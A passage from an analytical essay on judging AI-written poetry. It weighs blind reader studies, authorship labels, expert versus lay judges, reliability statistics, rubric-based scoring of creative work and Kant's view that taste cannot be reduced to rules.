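None of these experiments had readers come back to rate the poems again. Tohar's readers both read and heard each poem, but in one sitting. A better test would collect ratings on the first day, a week later and a month later. If the machine poems were ahead because they were easy, their lead should shrink over that time. The test would also need some mediocre human poems, since people may tire of any simple poem, whoever wrote it.

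A reader who likes a poem more after rereading it may have noticed something new in it, or she may have talked herself into admiring it because she had spent so long on it. Asking her to explain what she now sees would help to show which, since other readers could check her explanation against the text.

More time may not be enough for untrained readers. Richards gave his students a week with the poems, so they had time to reconsider Donne, and asked them to record how many times they had read each one.

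### Whether to hide the author

Readers apparently still think about who wrote a poem when the author's name is removed. Among people who received no label, Chen and colleagues found that a reader rated the poems she believed were written by a human 0.89 points higher than those she believed were machine-made, after allowing for differences between the poems themselves. Porter and Machery's labels made a difference of 0.81 points. The data can't show whether suspecting a machine lowered readers' ratings or disliking a poem made them suspect one. The readers gave their ratings first, but a suspicion can form while someone is still reading.

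The Japanese haiku test shows the same link. A statistical model given only a reader's ratings of a haiku predicted fairly well whether she would call it human, but it could not predict whether she would be right. The link seems to hold for pictures too. In an online quiz that Chen and colleagues also analysed, 47% of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did so thought a human had made it.

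Some people object to hiding the author because they think a poem is something one person says to another. The poet Lisa Russ Spaar says in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* that the point of poetry is to reach someone. Second Voice takes the idea further by citing Paul Celan, a Holocaust survivor, who wrote that no one bears witness for the witness. The line has much of its force because a survivor wrote it. A model could produce the same words, but it would not be a witness. If this view is right, a blind test removes part of the poem before people judge it.

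The opposing view is that a poem has to stand on its own. Second Voice offers two examples in support of Altman: readers don't think less of "Kubla Khan" because Coleridge said it came to him in an opium dream, or of the Homeric epics because they had no single author. But a reader can be indifferent to *which* people composed the *Iliad* and still care that people did. Roland Barthes argued in 1968 that the author should give way to the reader, in whom a text's many strands come together. Marklová and colleagues remark that a language model is almost exactly the kind of writer he described. Yet authorship still mattered to their Czech readers, who rated stanzas they thought were human at 2.3 and those they thought were machine-made at 1.0.

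The case for address is most convincing when a poem is testimony. A model that writes "I was there" is telling a falsehood, and a reader who finds out has a good reason to think less of the poem. When a poem makes no such claim, it is much less clear what is lost if a model wrote it. One of GPT-5's haiku describes morning light on frost in the print of a sandal, and the image is the same whoever wrote it. Requiring address of every great poem would also settle the question by definition, because no machine could then write a 10, whatever the words.

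In Porter and Machery's study, the AI label lowered the poems' scores for all 14 qualities, including rhythm. If readers were reacting to the absence of a speaker, the label should have made the poems seem less moving or meaningful without affecting their rhythm scores. Since a line has the same rhythm whoever wrote it, at least part of the label effect looks like prejudice. Part of it may also be prestige, because the human label named a famous poet. An experiment that credited the poems to unknown people would help to separate prejudice from prestige.

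Prestige can sometimes help readers, though. Orwell was sure that most of Richards's students would have revered the sonnet if they had known it was by Donne. That would have been snobbery, but it might also have kept them reading until they saw what was good about the poem. Readers are more patient with a difficult poem when they know its author is famous, and a blind test removes that reason for patience. Poems that need the patience, probably including many of the 10s, lose the most.

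Altman thought Cowen wouldn't care about a machine's 10 because people value the human behind the work. He compared poetry with chess and said the best players don't mind that computers are far stronger, because they care about beating the person across the board, and watching two programs play soon gets dull. In The Common Reader, Oliver doubts that poetry is enough like chess, and expects people to care if a model writes a truly great poem.

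People can admire human skill after a machine has surpassed it, as they do in chess. But a chess game has a winner regardless of what the spectators feel, while poetry has no result apart from what readers make of it. If readers lose interest in a poem once they learn that a model wrote it, they will stop rereading it, quoting it and arguing about it, which is how people find out that a poem is great. When Altman speaks of "a 10 on its technical merits", he assumes that somebody can establish the score without those activities.

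Porter and Machery's numbers provide a rough check of his prediction about caring. Readers rated the machine poems 1.05 points higher for their words, and an AI label lowered a poem's rating by 0.81. If the two effects simply add, an honestly labeled machine poem would still have outscored an honestly labeled human poem by about a quarter of a point. These readers cared who wrote the poem, but not enough to change their preference. However, they were choosing between easy and difficult verse, and may feel differently about a poem that takes more effort to read.

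Researchers can run a test without first deciding whether authorship should affect the score. They can collect blind ratings, disclose the author, give readers some time with the poem, and then collect ratings again. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports a study of short stories in which the machine versions often lost their advantage once readers learned who had written them. A poem that kept its rating after disclosure would satisfy both those who think authorship should count and those who don't. If the rating fell, researchers would still need to find out why, because a reader who feels deceived by false testimony has a better reason for lowering it than one who suddenly finds the rhythm worse.

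## Trained judges who could not write the best poems

Altman's reply to Cowen depends on judges who know much more about writing than these readers do, even if none of the judges could write a 10. The most informative experiment with such judges used prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers compete against three language models and then judge the results.

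### Young writers against three models

Nearly all of the 28 had finished or were taking an MFA, a master's degree in creative writing, at an American university, and only one was studying poetry. They were between 25 and 35. Almost all had published fiction in literary magazines, and several have since won fellowships or signed book contracts.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose 50 admired authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. A writer who picked one of them received 20 excerpts from that author's books, a description of the style and a detailed summary of another passage. She wrote her own version of that passage in 200 to 450 words. She had no time limit and earned $75. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

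For 30 of the authors, all living, Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further. They cut each author's complete works into short excerpts, had a model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's words. They left the passage that GPT-4o would later have to recreate out of this training.

The 28 writers then served as trained judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 college-educated lay judges. Judges read unlabelled human and machine versions of the same passage and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they were shown the original as well and chose the version closer to it in style. Three trained judges and five lay judges read each pair, and the majority in each group decided that group's verdict.

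| Share of pairs in which the AI version won | Trained judges | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted models, closeness in style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness in style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

On quality, the trained judges preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, and the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. Dropping the other two models from the second round doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT-4o had won only 12% of its comparisons before fine-tuning.

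The lay judges preferred AI writing in 56% of 150 pairs, which could easily be chance, though Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the preference consistent. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) removed most of that doubt in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, where a larger group of 516 lay readers clearly preferred the prompted models' writing. They also found that fine-tuning did not quite erase the difference between trained and lay judges. They estimate that a trained judge would pick the fine-tuned text for its quality 58% of the time and a lay reader 70%.

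A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained judges tended to dislike the texts that the detector rated most machine-like. Chakrabarty and colleagues could trace only about 16% of that tendency to clichés and other features of style that a program can count.

### The judges' reasons

Judges explained each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges most often wrote that a text flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Another marked a text down because it was "hard to grasp at first, had to reread". A trained judge preferred the same text for its idiosyncratic narrative voice, full of internet slang that suited a main character addicted to the internet.

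The trained judges wrote more than the lay judges, 126 words on average against 79, and more often quoted the lines they were referring to. They discussed point of view, imagery and syntax, and what each contributed to the passage. They also agreed with each other far more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, and the lay judges' was between 0.07 and 0.22.

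A judge can give detailed reasons and still credit the wrong writer. In one pair, both versions recreated a passage from Marilynne Robinson's novel *Housekeeping*. The fine-tuned version opens "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing" and ends with lost children forgiving a snow statue of a woman. A trained judge praised its rhythm, and a lay judge admired its sentence about how desire flavours a berry. The phrasing was largely the model's, but the thought about craving, the statue and a comparison with Lot's wife were Robinson's, and both competitors got them from the summary. The judges could tell who had expressed Robinson's ideas better, but not whether either competitor could have come up with them.

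A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which texts AI had written. One was "pretty horrified". Another began to doubt her own grasp of language, and a third went back to his work to ask, "What is something that can't be mimicked?" Several said they no longer trusted themselves to recognise AI writing.

The interviews probably made the writers feel worse than their record justified. Beforehand, each writer received ten pairs in which a judge had preferred the AI text to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had chosen the AI text over a colleague's. They saw none of the many cases in which they had preferred the human version. More important for Altman's argument, one writer said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. If so, a trained judge working through a paid batch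 of comparisons had used the lay judges' standard. But she may instead have been looking for an excuse after a surprise, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### What the writers' defeat proves

The experiment compared the model with early-career writers who were imitating other authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original passages out of the quality comparison because judges might have read them before or found them online. The fine-tuned model beat MFA students' imitations of Robinson, but the judges didn't compare its writing with Robinson's own. The model had also trained on each author's complete works, while the writers received 20 excerpts but could choose authors they already knew. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics.

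The result may not hold for poems either. A novelist leaves hundreds of thousands of words to train on, but Elizabeth Bishop published only about 100 poems. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of an author's text and the model's success, but all the authors they studied had written books of prose. Still, the experiment shows that trained readers don't always see through a machine. The trained judges had seemed to prefer human writing overwhelmingly, but their verdict changed once the model was trained differently.

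Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024), in *Pron vs Prompt*, had used a much stronger human opponent, the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron. He and GPT-4 Turbo each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, and both wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every title. GPT-4 wrote its synopses once in Spanish and once in English. Six critics and scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, against 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish.

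Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, but the marks from that contest still show how hard it is to spot a rare success. GPT-4's texts received the top mark for creativity 11 times in 360 assessments, but never twice for the same text, although three experts read each one. Each of those marks may have come from an expert who noticed something the other two missed, or the marks may have been scattered at random, since 11 random marks would usually land on 11 different texts too. Marco and colleagues would have had to show those texts to new judges to find out.

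The experts also got better at spotting GPT-4's work as they read more of it. If one judge reads hundreds of poems by the same model, the test may therefore be blind only at the start.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable contest in 2025 or 2026 in which leading poets judged blind, or in which they competed against a model and their peers judged. Tohar and colleagues used poems by leading Israeli poets, but students and graduates judged them. Some poets have judged imitations of themselves. Pollitt, though scornful, heard enough echoes of her own writing in ChatGPT's poem to be "anxious and unsettled all day". In PN Review's *Editorial* (2026), the poet who edits the magazine describes an imitation of his work as "not quite parody, not quite poem", though he thought a casual acquaintance might have taken it for his. Although a poet can judge better than anyone whether a poem sounds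 like her, she is a poor judge of how good it is, because she knows she did not write it and has a stake in the answer.

AI labs may have better evidence. On Conversations with Tyler, Foody told Cowen that Mercor was paying $150 an hour for "some of the best poets in the world". The poets' verdicts go to the labs that pay for them, so outsiders can't tell how good the poets are or what they thought of the models' poems.

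### Recognising what one cannot write

In some fields, recognising success is much easier than achieving it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in a formal language, a program can check it in seconds. A beginner at chess would lose to the world champion, but she can tell who won a finished game. In all these cases the rules determine the answer, and checking it only requires applying them.

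No such rules determine whether a poem is a 10. Judging a poem is more like judging whether a proof is elegant or a chess sacrifice is brilliant, and a beginner's opinion of those is not very reliable.

Altman's claim could still be true, because people often recognise things without applying rules. Second Voice cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that we know more than we can tell, and gives the example of an expert who sees disease in an X-ray before she can name the signs. A judge of poems might likewise know a 10 when she reads one. But the X-ray expert acquires her skill partly from later tests that show her when she was wrong. A judge of new poems gets much weaker correction. She mostly finds out what her colleagues thought, which may only teach her to agree with them.

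In 1862 Emily Dickinson, then unknown, sent four poems to Thomas Wentworth Higginson, an essayist who could not have written anything like them. Decades later he recalled recognising an original genius at once, but at the time he advised her to delay publishing, and her posthumous success may have changed how he remembered his first reaction. Even great writers can fail to recognise great work. André Gide, who later won the Nobel Prize, turned down the first volume of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

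In a 2016 study, the management researcher Justin Berg asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do, then compared their predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators, who devise acts, were better than managers at predicting the success of other people's novel acts, but not of their own. Their advantage was smaller if their own poor ideas had previously succeeded with audiences.

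If poetry is similar, practising poets should judge new poems better than editors who have never written any, and poets who have won praise for weak work may be worse judges than other poets. However, Berg measured success with audiences, and the tests on lay readers give little reason to think that popularity is a reliable sign of a 10. The creators in his study were also judging the kind of act they might have devised themselves. The study supports hiring poets as judges, but it does not show that a poet who writes 7s can recognise a 10.

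Altman's claim holds only if some judges can tell a 10 from an 8 when the poem is new and nobody has praised it yet. They must still be able to do this after a model has learned to produce exactly what they tend to like. A developer needs only a few such judges, but it needs some way to find them. An engineer can test a proof checker by giving it proofs with deliberate mistakes. Testing a judge of poetry in a similar way would require a supply of 10s that she has never seen.

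### How well experts agree

Psychologists who study creativity have worked without rubrics for decades. In 1982 Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique. A researcher gathers a set of works, such as poems written to the same instructions, and recruits people with experience in the field as judges. Each judge rates every work for creativity, using their own idea of what the word means, without criteria from the researcher and without conferring. The judges rate the works against one another, not against the best ever made. If the ratings agree well enough, the researcher averages them to measure each work's creativity.

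Experts usually agree, and the reliability of their combined ratings is generally above 0.70 and often above 0.90. But *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) found that novices' ratings of poems were inconsistent and did not match the experts'. The gap seems to be smaller for stories. In one comparison using students' short fiction, novices' average ratings correlated at 0.71 with experts'. Gifted young writers' ratings have come even closer to those of experts. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviewed such studies and concluded that novices may be poor judges but that "quasi-experts", people with some relevant training, may be a workable compromise.

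This is good evidence for preferring trained judges to lay ones when the poems are by students, as they usually are in this research. Student poems vary greatly in quality, which makes it easier for judges to agree. A panel that agrees on which of 100 student haiku are best has not shown that it can tell a very good poem from a great one. The MFA writers who would count as experts on a student's haiku may be only quasi-experts on a poem that deserves a 10.

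The technique also has no outside check. When novices and experts disagree, the researcher counts the novices as wrong, because the experts' consensus is the measure. That is reasonable for classroom work, but it doesn't help if the experts might all be wrong, as Cowen suspects of contemporary poets.

### What more judges can and cannot fix

One judge's rating of a poem is noisy, and the obvious remedy is to average several. If a single judge's ratings have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

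R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Suppose r is 0.30, so that 30% of the variation in one judge's ratings comes from differences between the poems and 70% is noise. Averaging ten judges' ratings keeps the variation between poems at 30 but cuts the noise from 70 to 7. The reliability of the average is then 30/(30 + 7), or 0.81, which most researchers would consider good.

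An r of 0.30 is plausible for poems. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* reports agreement of 0.38, on a similar scale, among the five readers in the Korean test of GPT-5.2. Four of the five ranked the human poems highest overall, and the other ranked the model's refined poems highest.

Now suppose the judges discard the weak poems and rate the rest again. The remaining poems are closer in quality. If the variation between poems falls from 30 to 7.5, and each judge's ratings are as noisy as before, the reliability of ten judges falls to 7.5/14.5, or about 0.52.

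| Judges | Reliability, all poems | Reliability, strong poems only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The judges are just as good as before, but their task is harder, so it now takes 40 of them to do what ten did. Although 40 survey participants are easy to find, it may be hard to find 40 people whose opinion of a poem that might be a 10 is worth having. These judges may also disagree more about great poems than about ordinary ones, which would add noise.

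Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. The formula counts everything they agree on as a real difference between the poems, including a shared preference for a fashionable style. Suppose that, of the original 30 points of agreed variation, 20 reflect quality and 10 reflect fashion. With an unlimited number of judges, the noise disappears and the reliability is perfect, but fashion still accounts for a third of the variation in the average scores. Among only the strong poems, the variation due to quality might fall from 20 points to 5 while the variation due to fashion stays at 10. Fashion would then account for two-thirds of the agreed variation, however many judges there are.

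Some of the writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews described such a bias. One said that an MFA "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way" and that many students arrive having read the same books. Another saw no difference between AI's homogenising voice and the homogenising impulse of American MFA programmes. Pollitt noticed the same style in ChatGPT's poem, which expressed pity "at a safe MFA-protected distance". If a model has picked up the style that writing programmes teach, a panel of their graduates might reward that style and agree closely with one another.

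A developer could recruit judges of different ages, countries and schools of poetry, whose biases would partly cancel out. These judges would agree less, and a developer who looked only at reliability would think the panel had got worse. Foody appears to understand this, since he told Cowen that he wants some consensus among exceptional people, but not too much.

### Substitutes for the missing judges

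Cowen suggested to Foody that perhaps we should enshrine an age's taste only when that age is at a peak. If the best films date from the 1960s and 1970s, as the economist Scott Sumner believes, a company could hire film evaluators from that time, since some are still alive. Cowen thought the same would work for heavy metal and the 1980s. It mostly fails for poetry, because the period he admires is too long ago. Geoffrey Hill, the one recent poet he named as an exception, died in 2016.

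Even where people who lived through a great period survive, they are not necessarily good judges of it. People today would also have to decide which period was great, and they would use the current taste that Cowen wants to avoid. A panel from the 1970s might favour films that resemble those of its own decade. Foody expected models eventually to learn the taste of every decade and match each user with the one that suits her. That might please users, but it abandons the idea that one poem can be a 10 for everybody.

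Cowen also asked whether a model could stand in for John Milton. Models can already imitate a dead poet's writing. Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad* describes a book that the poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram made with a model fine-tuned on the work of Gwendolyn Brooks, who died in 2000. But a model that writes like Brooks doesn't capture what she admired. It could calculate how probable a new poem's words are given her style, and a high probability would mean only that the poem resembles hers.

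*Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of simulated poets as judges. It collected 40 unpublished poems by five living professional Chinese poets and had GPT-4 Turbo interpret each poem under eight headings, such as imagery and rhythm. The poets scored the interpretations of their own poems from 0 to 100. Four models then scored the same interpretations, first with plain instructions and then in the role of the poet. For the role, each model received the poet's biography, the poet's views on poetry and critics' comments on the poet's work.

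| Average score for the interpretations | Plain instructions | Playing the poet |
|---|---|---|
| The poets themselves | 79.1 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.5 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 87.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1 | 91.0 |

All the models gave scores that were too high. Prompting them to play the poet brought two of them closer to the real poets' average and moved the other two further away. Wang and colleagues report better results with other versions of the prompt, including a 57% cut in GPT-4 Turbo's average error. But closeness to an average is a weak test, because a judge that gave every interpretation a 79 would almost exactly match the poets' average without being able to tell a good interpretation from a bad one. The models were also scoring explanations of poems, and the poets were the authorities on what they had meant, whereas a simulated Milton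 would have to judge a poem someone else wrote.

A researcher could test a simulated Milton, or at least a simulated Keats, by withholding some of the opinions in his letters and seeing whether the model predicted them. Commercial models have probably been trained on the letters, so the test would need a model trained only on other texts. But great poets have strong prejudices, which an accurate simulation would reproduce. Milton, in his note on the verse of *Paradise Lost*, called rhyme "the invention of a barbarous age". Cowen regretted that Wordsworth doesn't work for OpenAI, but Wordsworth reportedly dismissed a passage that Keats recited to him as a pretty piece of paganism, so he might have given Keats low marks.

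Known great poems are a more promising substitute than simulated great poets. A researcher can include them in pairwise comparisons as anchors, fixed points that show where on the scale a new poem falls. Looking at examples before rating can also help judges. *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research* describes an experiment with 200 students' drawings, in which five psychologists first looked at 16 examples covering the range of an earlier set. Their ratings and those of five artists all appeared to measure the same thing. Examples may help less at the top of the scale, because past 10s can't show a judge what a new kind of 10 would look like.

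Anchors are most useful for testing the judges. If a model's poem wins half its comparisons with undoubted 10s, it may be as good as they are, or the judges may be guessing because they can't tell a 10 from an 8. The pool therefore needs known 8s as well. If the judges choose the known 10s over the known 8s about 70% of the time, and choose the model's poem over the 8s equally often, its even record against the 10s is some evidence that it equals them. If they choose the known 10s over the 8s only 52% of the time, their opinion of the model's poem is worth very little, however distinguished they are. Estimating a win rate to within five percentage points takes almost 400 comparisons, and more if the same few judges make them all.

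Good judges may recognise the anchors, as they would any famous poem. Researchers might avoid this problem by asking judges to compare two early drafts of the same poem. A judge who knows the published text may still not know the drafts, and she could then say which is better without relying on the poem's reputation. Researchers could not assume that the later draft is better, though. Wordsworth spent decades revising *The Prelude*, and many critics prefer the version he started from.

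## Rubrics and what they leave out

Consensual assessment needs no written criteria, but it does need expert judges, and a company that wants to score millions of poems can't hire them for every one. It can instead pay experts to list what a good poem would contain, then have a cheaper grader, usually a language model, check each poem against the list.

On Conversations with Tyler, Foody said that a lab can afford to pay a poet $150 an hour because once the poet has taught a model something, the model applies it for billions of users. He compared the poet's work to an English professor writing a marking scheme for an assignment. The model gains points if its poem evokes an idea that belongs in a good response to the request, gains further points for a certain style, and loses points for saying the wrong thing. Mercor also uses models to review the experts' work, which helps it catch people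 who are tired or not trying.

Foody admitted that poetry is a hard case. An essay question is usually narrow enough for one rubric to fit every student's answer, but poetry is "very unbounded". When Cowen asked what he would most want for improving a model's poems, Foody said people who know what will amaze users. He preferred writers who are popular with readers to poets who had merely spent a lot of time in school. Rubrics from such writers might describe a popular poem better than they describe a 10.

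### How a rubric produces a score

In the simplest version, each criterion has a weight and a yes-or-no answer:

score = (total weight of the criteria the poem meets) / (total weight of all the criteria)

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula for medical and scientific questions. A model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question and labelled them essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7) or optional (0.3). Criteria for common mistakes had a weight of 0.9, which an answer earned by avoiding the mistake. Criteria written for each question worked better than one general list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives mistakes a negative weight instead, which is arithmetically equivalent.

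Suppose someone asks for a short poem about a parent who has died, and a poet writes four criteria. Here are two invented responses. The first is a rhymed quatrain:

> Your coat still hangs beside the kitchen door,  
> its pockets full of peppermints and twine.  
> I wear it when I sweep the workshop floor.  
> The sleeves are long. I tell myself they're mine.

The second doesn't rhyme:

> He isn't in the shed.  
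> He isn't at the gate.  
> I pour his tea and call him.  
> He isn't in the chair.  
> I pour his tea away.  
> He isn't in the shed.

| Criterion | Weight | Coat poem | Shed poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a concrete detail of the parent's life | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Conveys grief without naming it | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids stock phrases | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids repeating itself | 2 | Yes | No |
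| **Score** | | **10/10 = 1.0** | **8/10 = 0.8** |

The coat poem is competent, though a coat on a hook is a familiar way to show that its owner is dead. The shed poem says nearly the same thing four times. But the speaker has already looked in the shed, so the last line means that the search has started again, and the reader sees how bad things are only then. Someone could reasonably prefer the coat poem. Anyone who prefers the shed poem probably does so because of the repetition, for which it lost two points, and cutting the repetition to regain those points would ruin the poem.

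The rubric's author could allow repetition that adds meaning. But whoever applies the rubric would then have to judge whether this repetition adds meaning, and the rubric was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Standard advice is to avoid such criteria. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told the model that wrote their rubrics to keep the criteria objective and avoid vague ones. Their example of a good criterion is that the response should list exactly three examples.

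### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

Writers have produced much more thoughtful criteria than these. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight people who write or teach fiction to propose measures of creativity in a short story, using four headings from the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance's tests of creative thinking. The eight proposed 126, which the researchers grouped into 14 yes-or-no tests.

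| Heading | What the tests ask about |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Pacing; balance of scene and summary; literary devices; ending; coherence |
| Flexibility | Range of perspectives; balance of inner life and outward action; turns that are surprising but fitting |
| Originality | Theme; freedom from cliché; form |
| Elaboration | Setting the reader can sense; characters; subtext |

Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. Three experts read each story and gave a written reason for every answer. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Claude's passed 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, but their totals correlated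 at 0.69. They liked the *New Yorker* story best 89% of the time, which fits the totals.

These results are out of date, because far better models have replaced all three. The task was also fairly easy, since the professional stories were much better than the machine ones. Nobody checked whether a story that passed all 14 tests was better than one that passed 12. The average *New Yorker* story passed 12, so even a masterpiece could score only two points higher.

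Experts failed at least some of the *New Yorker* stories on every test. They passed the stories about 94% of the time on pacing, but only 64% of the time on originality of form and 61% on character development. If good stories often fail a test, failing it is weak evidence against a story. Chakrabarty and colleagues list several kinds of work that the tests would probably undervalue, such as a story confined to one viewpoint, a play in Brecht's manner that refuses to resolve, or an inventive work in a strict traditional form.

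The last of these matters most for poetry, because a great sonnet might get no credit for originality of form. The coherence test draws on one expert's remark that great writing "errs on the side of unity over disorder", which would count against *The Waste Land*. Other tests, such as the one on scene and summary, hardly apply to lyric poems.

### Four ways to miss a great poem

A rubric may omit a quality that makes a poem good. The psychologist Samuel Messick called this problem construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test covers less than the thing it is supposed to measure. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, apply the idea to creative writing. They argue that any finite list of criteria fixed in advance will leave something out, because a fine work may succeed in a way that the rubric's writer never anticipated. That is probably true, but the argument doesn't establish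 how much a rubric misses.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure what rubrics leave out for several kinds of writing, including stories posted on a Reddit forum. They used models to find criteria that separated popular stories from less popular ones, then trained one predictor on the stories' scores for those criteria and another on the stories themselves. Given one popular story and one less popular one, the criteria-based predictor picked the popular one 60.7% of the time with 8 criteria and 66.5% with 144. They estimate that adding more criteria would never take it beyond 66.8%. The predictor trained on the stories themselves reached 79%. This fell towards 73% when they removed the influence of features unrelated to quality, which was still well above the estimated limit for criteria.

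The two predictors also favoured different kinds of story. From 22 stories about a necromancer, the predictor that used criteria chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The predictor trained on whole stories chose a first-person account that opens "I was never one for grand gestures". Each ranked the other's choice about tenth. Over 7,236 machine-written stories, the first favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the second favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice, which are closer to what many readers of poetry look for.

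In predicting which stories editors chose for best-of lists, however, the criteria did as well as the predictor trained on whole texts. Perhaps editors use standards they could put into words, or perhaps neither predictor learned what distinguishes the best stories, since expert selections were often the hardest to predict. The Reddit results concern what a crowd likes, so they can't show how much a rubric would miss of what makes a poem a 10.

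**Two qualities may matter only in combination.** In Elizabeth Bishop's "One Art", the speaker keeps insisting that losing things is easy to master, while her losses grow from door keys to a person she loves. Neither the breezy tone nor the list of losses would be remarkable alone. A weighted sum misses this because it gives each feature the same points regardless of the rest of the poem. Qualities can also conflict. *What is Good?* (2026) notes that theories of good writing value both clarity and complexity, which are in tension. Under a weighted sum, a poem that sacrifices clarity loses points for it, however much the poem improves as a result.

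Zou and Xu's main objection to rubrics comes from one they built themselves, with six headings, each divided into two or three parts and some divided again. Annotators would feel that a paragraph failed as a whole but couldn't say which item was at fault, and having to blame one distorted the scores. Zou and Xu abandoned the rubric and recorded experts reasoning aloud instead. They give no figures for the rubric's failure, and they didn't test their new method against a rubric.

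Their mathematical argument also goes too far. A weighted sum can include strongly correlated criteria, not only independent ones as they say. It requires only that the value of one feature not depend on the others. A rubric writer who knows that two features work well together can add a criterion for the pair. Spangher and colleagues tried several kinds of predictor that could learn such combinations, and the predictions didn't improve. For popular stories, combinations seem to matter less than missing criteria. They could still matter a great deal in a few exceptional poems, whose effect on an average would be small.

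**Scores may stop rising once the work is good.** A poem that deserves an 8 and one that deserves a 10 will tie if both meet every criterion. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. It agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, because it often tied good answers or put them in the wrong order. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that the rubric did worse than a coin toss. The study used general requests and its final judge was itself a model, so the size of the drop may be different for poems.

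Criteria that nearly everyone meets can also dominate a total score. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), models beat Korean students by 18.35 points, and two formal criteria with scores close to the maximum supplied 44.7% of the lead. The readers' combined totals had a reliability of 0.82, but their creativity scores had a reliability of only 0.41. If every writer had excellent form, a rubric like this would have to distinguish them by the criteria that readers agree about least.

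**A poem may change the criteria.** Higginson, who had advised Emily Dickinson to delay publishing, and Mabel Loomis Todd edited the first collection of her poems after her death. They smoothed some of her rhymes and replaced many of her dashes with ordinary punctuation. A rubric that reflected their taste would have penalized features that later readers admired. This is worse than leaving those features out of the rubric, because applying it more carefully would have lowered her score.

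### Kant on rules and taste

Cowen put a more general objection to Foody. He summarised Immanuel Kant's view in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) as being that taste is exactly what a rubric cannot capture, and asked how Foody could want both taste and rubrics. Foody answered that people with taste could simply choose between pairs of responses until the model learned their preferences.

Kant says there is no science of the beautiful, because such a science would have to prove whether a thing is beautiful. If someone reads me a poem I don't like and then cites famous critics whose rules it follows, Kant says I would sooner conclude that the rules are wrong, or don't apply here, than let them overrule my taste. In the same way, a reader who finds the coat poem dull won't change her mind on learning that it scored 10 out of 10. But Kant thinks beauty is more than what each person happens to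 enjoy. When I call a poem beautiful, I claim that others ought to agree, even though I can't prove it to them.

The other part concerns how art is made, which for Kant takes genius, a talent for producing something that no definite rule could have specified. A student can learn everything in Newton's physics, but "one cannot learn how to write inspired poetry". A great work does provide a rule, but other people have to gather it from the finished work. The work may also spur another genius to originality and so to a new rule for art. Lesser artists form a school and teach the rules they draw from the work, and on this account a rubric can at best describe such a school.

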